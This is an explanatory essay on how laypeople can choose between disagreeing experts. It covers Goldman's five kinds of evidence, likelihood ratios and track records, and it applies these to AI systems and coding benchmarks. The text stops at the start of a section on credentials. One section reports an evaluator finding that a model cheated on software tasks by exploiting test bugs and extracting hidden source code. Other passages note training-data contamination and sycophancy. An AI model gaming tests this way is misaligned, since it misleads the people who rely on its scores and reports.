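# Five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between disagreeing experts

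## The problem: two experts disagree and you cannot judge the question yourself

The novice/2-expert problem is whether, and how, a person who cannot judge a subject can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon advises a patient with torn knee cartilage to have an operation. A sports physician looks at the same scan and prescribes six months of exercises instead. The patient cannot read the scan, does not know the clinical trials, and has to decide by the end of the month.

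The American philosopher Alvin Goldman named the problem, and in *Experts* (2001) he traced it back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. Goldman's novice has no opinion on the disputed subject, or none they trust enough to use in judging the experts. Novices therefore can't judge experts the way experts judge each other. A cardiologist can compare a colleague's claims with her own beliefs about hearts, then rely on the colleagues who pass that check when she assesses others. A patient can do neither without beliefs about hearts to start from.

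Goldman also sets aside the option of studying until one is no longer a novice. Lack of time, money or ability keeps the patient a novice at least until the decision is due. Goldman asks only whether a novice can have good reason to give one expert greater credence than the other, which need not mean believing either of them outright. A patient who comes to think, for good reasons, that the surgeon is somewhat more likely to be right meets this standard.

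His model for how this might work is a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees. Neither check requires a prior view about who did it. Are there similar checks on experts, whose claims rest on learning instead of eyesight?

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman is concerned with intellectual experts, not violinists or billiards players, though he admits that the line between them is rough. He defines an expert in a subject as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about it and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. The expert must also have more true beliefs or fewer false ones than the vast majority of people. Someone who is only slightly less wrong than a badly mistaken population is still not an expert, so Goldman also requires a minimum standard.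 He concedes that nobody can say exactly where it lies.

Goldman then separates two kinds of question. Primary questions are the ones the subject exists to answer, such as whether the operation will help. Secondary questions are about the evidence and opinions in the field, such as what the trials found and what leading surgeons make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both, but knowledge of the secondary questions is enough to be an expert in the weak sense. If two people hold sharply opposed views across a whole subject and one of them is largely wrong, that person is not an expert in the strong sense, however well read. Two doctors who disagree about a single knee may both be experts, one of whom has applied her knowledge badly in this case. The novice does not know which situation they are in, so Goldman speaks of putative experts, meaning people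 who claim to be experts, or whom others call experts, whether or not they are.

Defining expertise by truth is controversial. The philosopher John Hardwig had already rejected the idea in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), because it is often impossible to say whose view is true, so on such a definition even an expert might be unable to say who the experts are. He preferred to look for sustained and relevant inquiry, which people can observe more easily. Grundmann raises a different objection in *Experts*. He imagines Max, who cannot do any complex mathematics but whose close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, answers every question he asks. Max therefore forms a great many mathematical beliefs, nearly all of them true. He has more true beliefs about mathematics than most people, and enough to meet any reasonable minimum. Grundmann thinks it obvious that Max is no expert, and proposes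 that an expert must have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and be sufficiently competent as a result.

Max may not refute Goldman's definition, because the requirement of skill with new questions may exclude him. Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*, say that a requirement of this kind rules out people who can only adopt what others believe. But Goldman allows an expert to consult outside equipment and data banks, and it is hard to see why the expert could not also consult a brilliant friend. Max's answers are about as good as Andrew's, yet a novice who has already heard from Andrew learns nothing more by asking Max. According to Eder and Brössel, no definition of an expert is widely accepted. A novice can manage without one, since the rival definitions mostly agree that an expert's answers in the subject are more likely to be right than a layperson's.

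Another of Goldman's distinctions, between esoteric and exoteric statements, explains why the patient cannot simply listen to both doctors and pick the better case. A novice can check whether exoteric statements are true but cannot check esoteric ones, and much of what the doctors say will be esoteric. Sometimes the patient doesn't understand the vocabulary, as when the surgeon describes the tear in technical terms. Sometimes the patient understands a statement ("this tear will not heal by itself") but still cannot check it. Goldman holds that the distinction depends on the hearer's position, so an esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. The surgeon's claim that the patient will walk without pain by the spring is esoteric on the day of the appointment but exoteric by the summer, when the patient knows whether it was true.

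A novice has the same difficulty judging whether one statement supports another. Even a patient who accepted all the surgeon's evidence would struggle to judge how strongly it supports an operation, and the physician will probably say that it does not support one.

### Blind trust and default trust

Goldman was answering philosophers who had left novices with very little to go on. One of them, Hardwig, began by noting that people believe far more than they could ever check. His main example is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. He argued that a person who thought everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts. He concluded that a layperson has good reason to believe something if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it, even when the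 layperson could not follow the expert's reasons.

In a later paper, from 1991, Hardwig called such trust blind. Goldman objects to the word because it seems to imply that a layperson can have no rational justification for trusting an expert. That view is harsher than the one in the 1985 paper, where Hardwig calls the deferring layperson's belief rationally justified. Hardwig is much less reassuring about disagreement. A footnote mentions conflicting medical opinions as an excruciating practical problem for the patient, and his only advice is that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the subject. Hardwig grants that if the best experts are divided, the layperson has no method for settling the matter. They must suspend belief or, if they cannot, choose on some basis that is admittedly not rational.

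Still, Hardwig's layperson can ask other physicians about the local cardiologists, and he can refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. Goldman includes both checks among his kinds of evidence. He adds that a patient who lacks the surgeon's reasons for operating and the physician's reasons for not operating may still have reasons of their own for thinking that one doctor's grounds are better than the other's. Goldman claims only that a novice can have such reasons, not that every novice does or that they are easy to come by, and he says Hardwig gave this possibility too little attention.

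Anyone who takes another's word runs a risk, since the speaker may be lying or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability problem. Requiring hearers to first collect evidence that people are generally reliable looks hopeless, because nobody has checked enough of what they have heard. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, writing about testimony in general, therefore give hearers a default right to accept what they are told without any evidence about the speaker, unless there is stronger reason not to.

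Goldman is not convinced that such a principle is necessary. Small children, he suggests, mostly hear adults talk about things the child can see the adult looking at, and this may be decent evidence that people usually know what they are talking about. But he does not insist on this, because his argument holds whether or not the principle is needed. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car, you may well be entitled to believe them. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you lose that entitlement because of what you have learned about the speaker.

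The default right to believe what a speaker says doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. The patient has as much default right to believe the surgeon as the physician, but cannot believe both. Any reason to favour one doctor has to come from what the patient finds out about the two of them or about other people's opinions.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a novice might find out. He does not claim that the list is complete. In his lettering, with the knee as the example, they are:

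- (A) The arguments that the experts present for their own views and against their rival's. The patient might hear the two doctors discuss the scan together.
- (B) Agreement from other putative experts. The patient might ask what most knee specialists would advise.
- (C) Appraisals by meta-experts, that is, by people able to judge who is an expert in a subject. Credentials belong here, since a medical board that certifies a surgeon has made such a judgement in advance.
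- (D) The experts' interests and biases. The surgeon may earn a fee from the operation, and the physician may own a share in the exercise clinic.
- (E) The experts' past track records, meaning how often their earlier answers in the subject proved right.

The letters follow the order of Goldman's discussion, but a novice does better to take the five kinds of evidence in the order E, C, B, D, A. Goldman suggests that track records (E) may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that verified track records can also support the use of ratings and numbers, which would otherwise depend on people the novice has no more reason to trust than the original two experts. Credentials (C) come before numbers (B) because a count of experts is worth little until the novice can tell who belongs in it. Information about interests (D) is often comparatively easy to get, but it mostly gives a reason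 to trust someone less, and the novice still needs a reason to trust somebody. Arguments (A) come last because they consist largely of esoteric statements. Later critics have also asked whether a novice can apply any of these tests without already being something of an expert.

### How much one piece of evidence is worth

To compare evidence of such different kinds it helps to have a common measure, and Goldman takes one from probability theory. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of getting that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. It multiplies the odds of the claim:

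new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a patient thinks an operation is as likely as not to help them, which is odds of 1 to 1. In this invented example, their surgeon recommends operating on 80 of every 100 patients the operation would help and 40 of every 100 it would not. Her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so it moves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. If she instead recommended it to only 10 of every 100 patients it would not help, the ratio would be 8 and the odds would move to 8 to 1, about 89 per cent. A surgeon who recommends the operation to everybody has a ratio of 1, so her advice, however confident, doesn't change the odds.

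Now the physician advises against the operation. If he does so for 40 of every 100 patients whom it would help and 80 of every 100 whom it would not, his advice has a ratio of one half. Multiplying this by the first surgeon's ratio gives 2 × ½ = 1, so the patient is back at even odds. Default trust doesn't help the patient here, because two equally credible and opposed opinions cancel out. Suppose instead that the physician advises against the operation for only 10 of every 100 patients whom it would help, and still for 80 of every 100 whom it would not. His ratio is then one eighth, the odds fall to 1 to 4, and the patient should think the operation only 20 per cent likely to help.

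Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the doctors' opinions are conditionally independent. This means that if you already knew whether the operation would help, learning one doctor's opinion would not help you predict the other's. Doctors who learned from the same teacher or rely on the same faulty scan do not meet this condition.

Real patients will hardly ever have such figures. The ratio is still useful because it shifts the question from how sure the surgeon sounds to how often she would recommend this operation to someone it could not help. Each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence can give a novice a rough idea of the answer.

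### When the expert is an AI system

The patient might also ask a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose. Its answer may not count as expert testimony, because most philosophical accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to inform the hearer. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) presumes that current AI systems have no intentions, but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree.

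Others give reasons beyond intention for denying that such systems are experts. Kim (2024), in *Can AI become an Expert?*, starts from Goldman's description of an expert and argues that the role also involves trust, explainability and responsibility. Kim argues that laypeople can roughly guess what a human expert wants and believes, even when the expert is lying, but have no idea when an AI system will produce a falsehood or why. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a related problem about research. Philosophers of science largely accept that scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust each other, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. An opaque AI application is not such an agent. *Experts or Authorities?* proposes that the expert is the combination of a human and the AI system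 they have made their own.

These arguments are mostly about standing. Kim asks whether society should give AI the authority of experts, but a patient can leave that question open and still want to know whether the program is more likely to be right than the surgeon. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the corresponding choice between two competing AI systems, in a subject the user does not know, the "subject/2-AI" problem. He would also widen the definition of an epistemic authority to include anything that indicates the truth strongly enough for a person to believe accordingly. Bell replies that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees, and that a new definition does not help anyone choose between two systems.

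Bell proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, in the way that a scientist uses a model. The user reasons about the human case and applies the conclusion to the AI system, as long as the relevant features are similar and no known difference undermines the inference. Bell thinks consensus, track record, and interests and biases also help a user choose between two AI systems, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be correct. He finds no difference between people and AI systems that would change this.

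That last judgement seems too quick. One difference on Bell's list is that developers adjust these systems after their initial training, partly using people's ratings of their answers. Bell himself says that sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, affects whether users have good reason to rely on it. A patient who tells the system they hope to avoid surgery may get a different answer from one who doesn't. The analogy is therefore a good starting point, but each kind of evidence needs a separate check before a user applies it to a machine. Bias is hard to carry over, since Bell's nearest equivalent to an expert's interests is the wrongful omission of material from the training data. Track record needs the least adjustment. Bell counts it as identical in the two cases, and a wrong diagnosis is equally wrong whether it comes from a doctor or a program.

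## Checking past answers against what later happened

A track record may be the novice's best evidence, but collecting one seems to take knowledge that novices lack, because somebody has to know the right answers to count how often an expert has been right. Goldman raises this difficulty himself. He replies that an esoteric statement, which novices can't check, can become exoteric, or checkable by novices, once events have settled it.

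### How later events help a novice

Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in a Santa Fe street on that day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can infer that she has some way of finding things out that they don't have, even if they don't know what it is.

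Repairs give novices more frequent chances to check experts. Most people don't know how to fix a broken air conditioner, but they can feel whether the room cools down after a mechanic tries something. Goldman extends this to cars and living bodies, adding that the system should recover faster than untreated ones do. That condition matters a lot for bodies, since colds and many sore knees get better without help.

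The expert might also have been lucky. A guesser is right about half the time on yes/no questions, but Goldman points out that experts often choose from a huge number of possible answers. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who planned the first moon landing had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many. Suppose a competent doctor's choice of medicine works for half her patients, and a medicine picked at random would work for one in 10,000. A single cure is then 5,000 times as likely if the doctor is competent as if she picks at random, which is a likelihood ratio of 5,000. Someone who is always right would have to answer 13 yes/no questions to reach that ratio against a coin-tosser.

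Few fake experts choose at random, though. A quack with painkillers will relieve plenty of headaches. It is fairer to compare an expert's results with those of doing what an ordinary person would have tried, or of doing nothing. By that standard, a cured headache is weak evidence of medical skill. A moon landing is still very strong evidence, but it shows the skill of a large organisation and does not tell a novice which of its members to trust.

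Goldman accepts that novices will only occasionally be able to find out experts' records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. But Goldman thinks that a few verified records can help novices judge other experts too. If some experts have proved themselves and then train others, the trainees plausibly have similar knowledge and methods. Proven experts can also vouch for people they did not train. A patient who learns that one surgeon's patients do unusually well therefore has some reason to trust the colleagues she taught or recommends.

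An expert's track record is better evidence about the expert than about the people she trained or the colleagues she endorses. Goldman notes that some experts put more effort into teaching than others, or apply stricter standards before they certify a trainee, so the novice also needs to know something about the training. A surgeon with excellent results may be a poor judge of colleagues whose patients she never sees.

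### Collecting and counting past answers

A novice can judge an expert's record more fairly by choosing which answers to check before finding out how they turned out. The set might be every forecast in an economist's annual newsletter over ten years, or every patient a doctor treated for one complaint in one year. Experts advertise their successes, and chance alone produces some impressive ones. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. A novice who hears only about that person, because of the perfect record, will badly overrate their skill.

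The novice has to leave out answers that nothing could show to be wrong, such as "Interest rates may come under pressure", which gives no date or amount. A usable prediction names an outcome that both sides would recognise and a time by which it should happen. Predictions that come with a probability should be checked in groups, because a forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it does not happen. The novice needs to gather all the forecaster's 70 per cent forecasts and see whether about seven in ten came true.

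An expert's wrong predictions take more work to find than the correct ones. An analyst who predicted each of the last three recessions is less impressive if she also predicted seven others in the same period that never happened.

The count also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as always giving the most common answer or predicting that next year will resemble this one. An expert who can't beat that baseline has shown no special ability, even with a high score.

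Finally, an expert's record is a better guide when the old questions resemble the new one in subject and difficulty. A surgeon may predict very well how broken wrists will heal but be no better than average with knees. Experts rarely disagree about easy questions, so a question that has divided two of them is probably harder than most of those in their records. If it is, both experts will be less reliable on it than their records indicate.

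### Working out the odds

Suppose a clinic prescribed six months of exercises to 20 earlier patients with torn cartilage. The physician and the surgeon each wrote down beforehand whether each patient would be free of pain at the end. The physician was right about 18 patients and the surgeon about 12. Now the physician says exercises will free the new patient of pain, and the surgeon says they won't.

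One of them must be right and the other wrong. Taking the records at face value, the physician has a 0.9 chance of being right about any patient and the surgeon a 0.6 chance. Assume also that their errors are independent. Then:

- the physician is right and the surgeon wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- the surgeon is right and the physician wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

In all other cases the two would have agreed, and they haven't. The odds for the physician are therefore 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86 per cent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two experts' success rates, the general formula is:

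odds that expert 1 is right = p₁ × (1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂ × (1 − p₁))

Success rates from records as short as twenty answers tend to be too extreme. An expert who had been right five times out of five would count as infallible, and the formula would divide by zero. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The physician's rate becomes 19 out of 22 and the surgeon's 13 out of 22, so the odds are (19 × 9) ÷ (13 × 3), or about 4.4 to 1, which gives an 81 per cent probability that the physician is right. The correction matters less as records grow. With 180 and 120 right out of 200, it would lower the odds only from 6 to about 5.8.

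Chance could explain 12 right answers out of 20 much more easily than 18. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get 12 or more right about one time in four, but 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts.

The formula also assumes that the starting odds are even and that each doctor is equally accurate about patients who recover and patients who don't. If 16 of the 20 patients recovered, a rule of always predicting recovery would have been right 16 times. That beats the surgeon and nearly matches the physician, but the rule can't help anyone tell which patients won't recover. If the physician was right about all 16 who recovered but wrongly predicted recovery for two of the four who didn't, his prediction of recovery has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, which is 2, rather than the 9 that the formula gives. The new patient's odds of recovery are then 4 to 1 before the physician's prediction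 and 8 to 1 after it, so they are good mainly because most patients recover. A novice should therefore ask for separate accuracy figures for each outcome, if they are available.

The patient doesn't have to assume that the doctors' mistakes are independent either, because both doctors made predictions about the same people. If they never misjudged the same patient, they disagreed about ten patients and the physician was right about eight of them, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the surgeon was also wrong about both patients the physician misjudged, they disagreed about six, and the physician was right every time. When two experts have answered the same questions, their past disagreements are the closest match to the present one, though there may be too few to provide strong evidence.

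### When experience makes people accurate

Often a novice can't find even twenty checkable answers, but they can still ask whether the expert works in a field where practice makes people accurate. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of experienced professionals, had long taken different views of this question but found that they largely agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. That opportunity includes prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback, as Global Crisis Blog (2009) summarises their conditions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, connect the two conditions by noting that experience can give accurate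 feedback only if the task is predictable.

An air-conditioning mechanic finds out within the hour whether a repair worked. A surgeon who sees her patients a week after operating, but never a year after, learns a lot about infections and stitches but little about whether the operation was worth having. She may judge the first very well and the second poorly, yet feel equally sure of both.

Politics provides much worse conditions for learning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidency. He then waited to see what happened. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the experts made some 28,000 predictions. On average they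 were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident.

Collins stresses that other people forecast even worse than experts do. A novice choosing between a political expert's forecast and their own hunch should still prefer the expert's, and should probably prefer a simple projection of the recent trend to both. An average also hides differences between individuals. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a later forecasting project, sponsored by the US intelligence community, suggested that forecasting talent can be spotted and cultivated. A field's poor average should therefore lower a novice's expectations of an unknown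 expert in it, but an expert's own record, if it is long enough, can outweigh that average.

The conditions that help an expert learn also tend to help a novice check the expert's answers. A mechanic learns from quick, clear results, and the customer can use the same results to judge the mechanic. But experts sometimes get feedback that novices don't. For example, a pathologist may receive laboratory results that no patient sees. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, not calculation. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without any feedback on that eclipse. Slow or unclear results are therefore a stronger reason to doubt an expert's hunches than to doubt a calculation that other people have repeated.

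### Three difficulties with track records

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that track records help novices far less than Goldman hopes. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that a better record of repairs can help a customer choose between two mechanics, but only to a limited extent. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A customer might ask how often friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but the friends may drive differently or on different roads. Levy says a proper comparison would require assigning a wide sample of drivers to mechanics at random.

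He is right that a good result after a treatment doesn't show that the treatment was necessary. A patient who walks without pain after a knee operation can't tell whether exercises would have worked as well. Goldman's condition about untreated systems was meant to deal with this problem, but a single customer usually has no untreated system to look at. A garage customer can sometimes check something easier, for example by asking to see the old brake pads and measuring them against the manufacturer's minimum thickness. They can also have the car inspected by a garage that won't be doing the work. Medical researchers do run the kind of randomised comparison Levy describes, and a patient can ask whether one exists for their complaint, though judging its quality again takes expertise.

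Levy also discusses harder cases, in which experts dispute the outcomes themselves. Lockdowns during the COVID pandemic probably prevented many deaths from the virus, but they probably also slowed the economy and harmed people through isolation, and the size of each effect is hard to measure. Levy compares them with the 2008 recession. One estimate attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to it, and another attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries. Other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. Deaths are easy to count, but if experts cannot agree on what happened to them, Levy asks, how can a novice score anyone's predictions about them?

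Novices can check only some kinds of prediction. If an epidemiologist forecast the number of people in hospital on a given date, anyone can later compare the forecast with the hospital figures. Nobody can observe how many people would have been in hospital without a lockdown. A good record on forecasts that can be checked shows that the epidemiologist understands how infections spread, but it gives little evidence on whether the lockdown did more good than harm, which was the question in dispute. In such cases the old questions don't resemble the new one closely enough, and Levy notes that rivals will argue over this, each claiming that the other's past successes are irrelevant. Dishonest parties can also attack the records themselves. Levy's example is the claim by people who deny climate change that scientists have manipulated the temperature record.

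Levy concedes that some records are easy to read, but argues that disputes with such records don't last: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This is a good reason to expect no easy answer in disputes that have been public for decades. It is a much weaker reason in private disputes, because nobody has already compared the patient's two doctors. New evidence also keeps arriving, as predictions that novices couldn't check last year become checkable this year.

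Tetlock's project gives mixed evidence on Levy's claim that people will already have used any record they could use. Political experts had long made public forecasts, and events kept showing who was right, yet nobody scored the forecasts systematically until Tetlock spent almost two decades doing it. That counts against the claim. But Tetlock had to ask his experts precise questions to get forecasts he could score, so in an important sense the usable record did not exist until he made it. A novice can do the same on a small scale by asking both experts to write down what they expect to happen, and by when. If part of the decision can wait until the first of those dates, the novice can check what happened before making that part.

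### Test scores as track records

An AI system can build a long record very quickly. A benchmark tests every system on the same questions and counts misses as well as hits, which seems to satisfy most of the requirements for a good record. Levy says he has little hope of understanding how a large language model works but can easily see when ChatGPT breaks down, because it produces nonsense or nothing at all. A fluent wrong answer is more dangerous because a user may not notice it, but a benchmark with known answers ought to catch it.

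SWE-bench Verified shows how this can go wrong. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fault that programmers had reported and fixed in publicly available software. The AI system receives the report and the faulty software, writes a repair, and passes if the repaired software passes a set of tests that the system never sees. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers checking each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Most often, the tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular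 function name, so correct repairs failed.

That percentage comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A system that failed all of them and passed everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so a system that was better at programming had little room to score higher. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it could not reveal how many of the remaining tasks had tests that were too lenient.

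OpenAI also found that some systems had seen answers during training, because the tasks came from public software, which AI developers use as training material. When OpenAI had one model question three others, including systems from Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its identifying number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of such material. A system that has seen the answers may still be skilled, but its score is no longer a reliable measure of that skill.

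OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. A few months later it withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. One review, in which AI agents did most of the checking and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI sells systems that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people believe, but others had reached similar conclusions. One person checked the full set and found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, according to the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from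 its rankings because some systems had copied solutions from the software's recorded history.

The scores were a hint that something was wrong. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the engineers' count, 34.1 per cent of the tasks were broken, including 9.4 per cent whose main fault was a test so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass. A system that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score about 75 per cent. To score higher, it must also have passed tasks with unfair or misleading requirements, either by guessing what the hidden tests checked for or by having already seen it.

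A novice can't audit a benchmark, but can find out whether its questions are public, how old they are, and whether anyone has checked them. In forecasting contests, entrants answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no training material can contain the results. But the organisers can't score the answers until the events have happened, which may take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the system.

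### When a system cheats on the test

Once the outcome is known, it is usually clear which of a human expert's answers were right. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this harder to judge in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

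The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| How the cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR instead judged from the general trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the system was not far ahead of its rivals.

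Which row suits a user depends on what they want from the system. A business owner who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that merely passes the tests is no use to them. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as success. An owner who can see only that the tests passed is in a worse position than METR, because they can't tell a real repair from a faked one. They need a check that the system could not tamper with. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a system cheats, so the same system may behave differently for the owner.

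### Uneven ability

People usually infer a good deal from a few answers. Someone who can explain a theorem can probably add up a bill, and someone who gets easy questions wrong will probably fail hard ones. These inferences work fairly well for people, because those who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but they often fail for AI systems. In a trivia tournament organised by Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026), one AI system had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It worked out the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon instead of nitrogen with 93 per cent confidence.

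Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people predict which problems an AI system will solve from how hard the problems are for humans, and that they revise their expectations after seeing its results much as they would for a person. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, in which people saw an AI system get one question right or wrong and then judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent, predictable ways. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what the systems can do and what people expect. After a strong system answers several difficult questions well, users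 may trust it with one it will get wrong.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer systems may be less uneven. But better models do not stop users from generalising from human abilities. A novice can guard against this by keeping a separate record of right and wrong answers for each kind of question, and by being cautious about applying the record for one kind to another. An average score across many subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. In the trivia tournament, the 16 AI systems ranged from 30 to 80 per cent accuracy and differed markedly in which subjects they were good at.

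### How well users learn from an AI system's record

Gor and colleagues also measured how well people adjust their trust over time. Their 23 human players were experienced at trivia competitions and formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates. The teams knew the AI systems only by nicknames and had to judge them by what they saw them do. An AI teammate could answer by itself and lose points for the team if it was wrong, so the humans could mute it for the rest of the game.

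An AI teammate's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, and those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of the mutings came later than they should have, when the system might already have lost points. One team muted its system immediately after an early blunder, in which it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90 per cent confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ.

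These players had close to ideal conditions for learning, because they knew the game well and learned the right answer within moments. Most people who use AI systems at work have neither advantage, and will probably take longer to notice that a system is unreliable. The tournament also gives a reason to rely on a count of a system's past results rather than its stated confidence. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the right answer.

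People may also read the same record differently depending on who they think produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures. They told some participants that the sequences came from an AI system's stock market predictions, others that they came from a human forecaster's, and others that they came from dice. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Past successes influenced them most when they thought the sequence came from a human, less when they thought it came from an AI system, and least when they thought it came from dice.

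Ignoring past results makes sense for dice, but it is less clear why eight results from an AI system should count for less than eight from a person. The experiment can't show which weight was correct, and a short record of stock-market predictions may deserve little weight whoever made it. Applying the same formula to both records, with the same correction for small samples, at least avoids favouring one source without a reason.

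### When the system changes

A surgeon's ten-year record describes the same person a new patient will see, but an AI product's record may describe a model the developer has since replaced under the same name. The rise in SWE-bench Pro scores shows how quickly such records can go out of date, even allowing for the test's flaws. A failure from last year is therefore weak evidence that the current version will fail.

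A model's past successes carry over to its successor more reliably than its past failures, but not perfectly. Goldman's inference from experts to their trainees offers a rough guide. A new model from the same developer has probably had much of the same training material and methods, so the old model's good record is some reason to expect good answers, though a weaker one than the new model's own record would be. A model may also perform differently when it can search the web or works under different instructions. A score should come with the exact version, the date and the tools available.

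Because AI systems answer quickly, a user can test them and keep their own record of the results. A shop owner choosing between two AI systems for tax questions could collect 40 questions from earlier years that the tax office has since settled, and put them to both systems the way she would normally ask. Unlike the questions in a public benchmark, hers are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data. She should start a fresh conversation for each question and not mention which answer she hopes for, because a sycophantic system might give it to her. It also helps to ask each question several times, since a system may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If a system can look up old rulings on the web, its score will be a good guide only to new questions whose answers it can also look up.

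She can then count how often each system was right on the questions where they disagreed. If there are enough of these questions, she can do this separately for income tax, payroll and sales tax. If she keeps the 40 questions, she can repeat the comparison whenever either developer releases a new version.

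## Using credentials and the ratings of other experts

Most people who consult an expert never see the expert's track record. A patient who can't find out how a surgeon's earlier patients did can still read the certificates on her wall, or ask a family doctor what he thinks of her. In both cases the patient relies on the judgement of a meta-expert, someone better able to judge who is an expert.

### What a credential certifies

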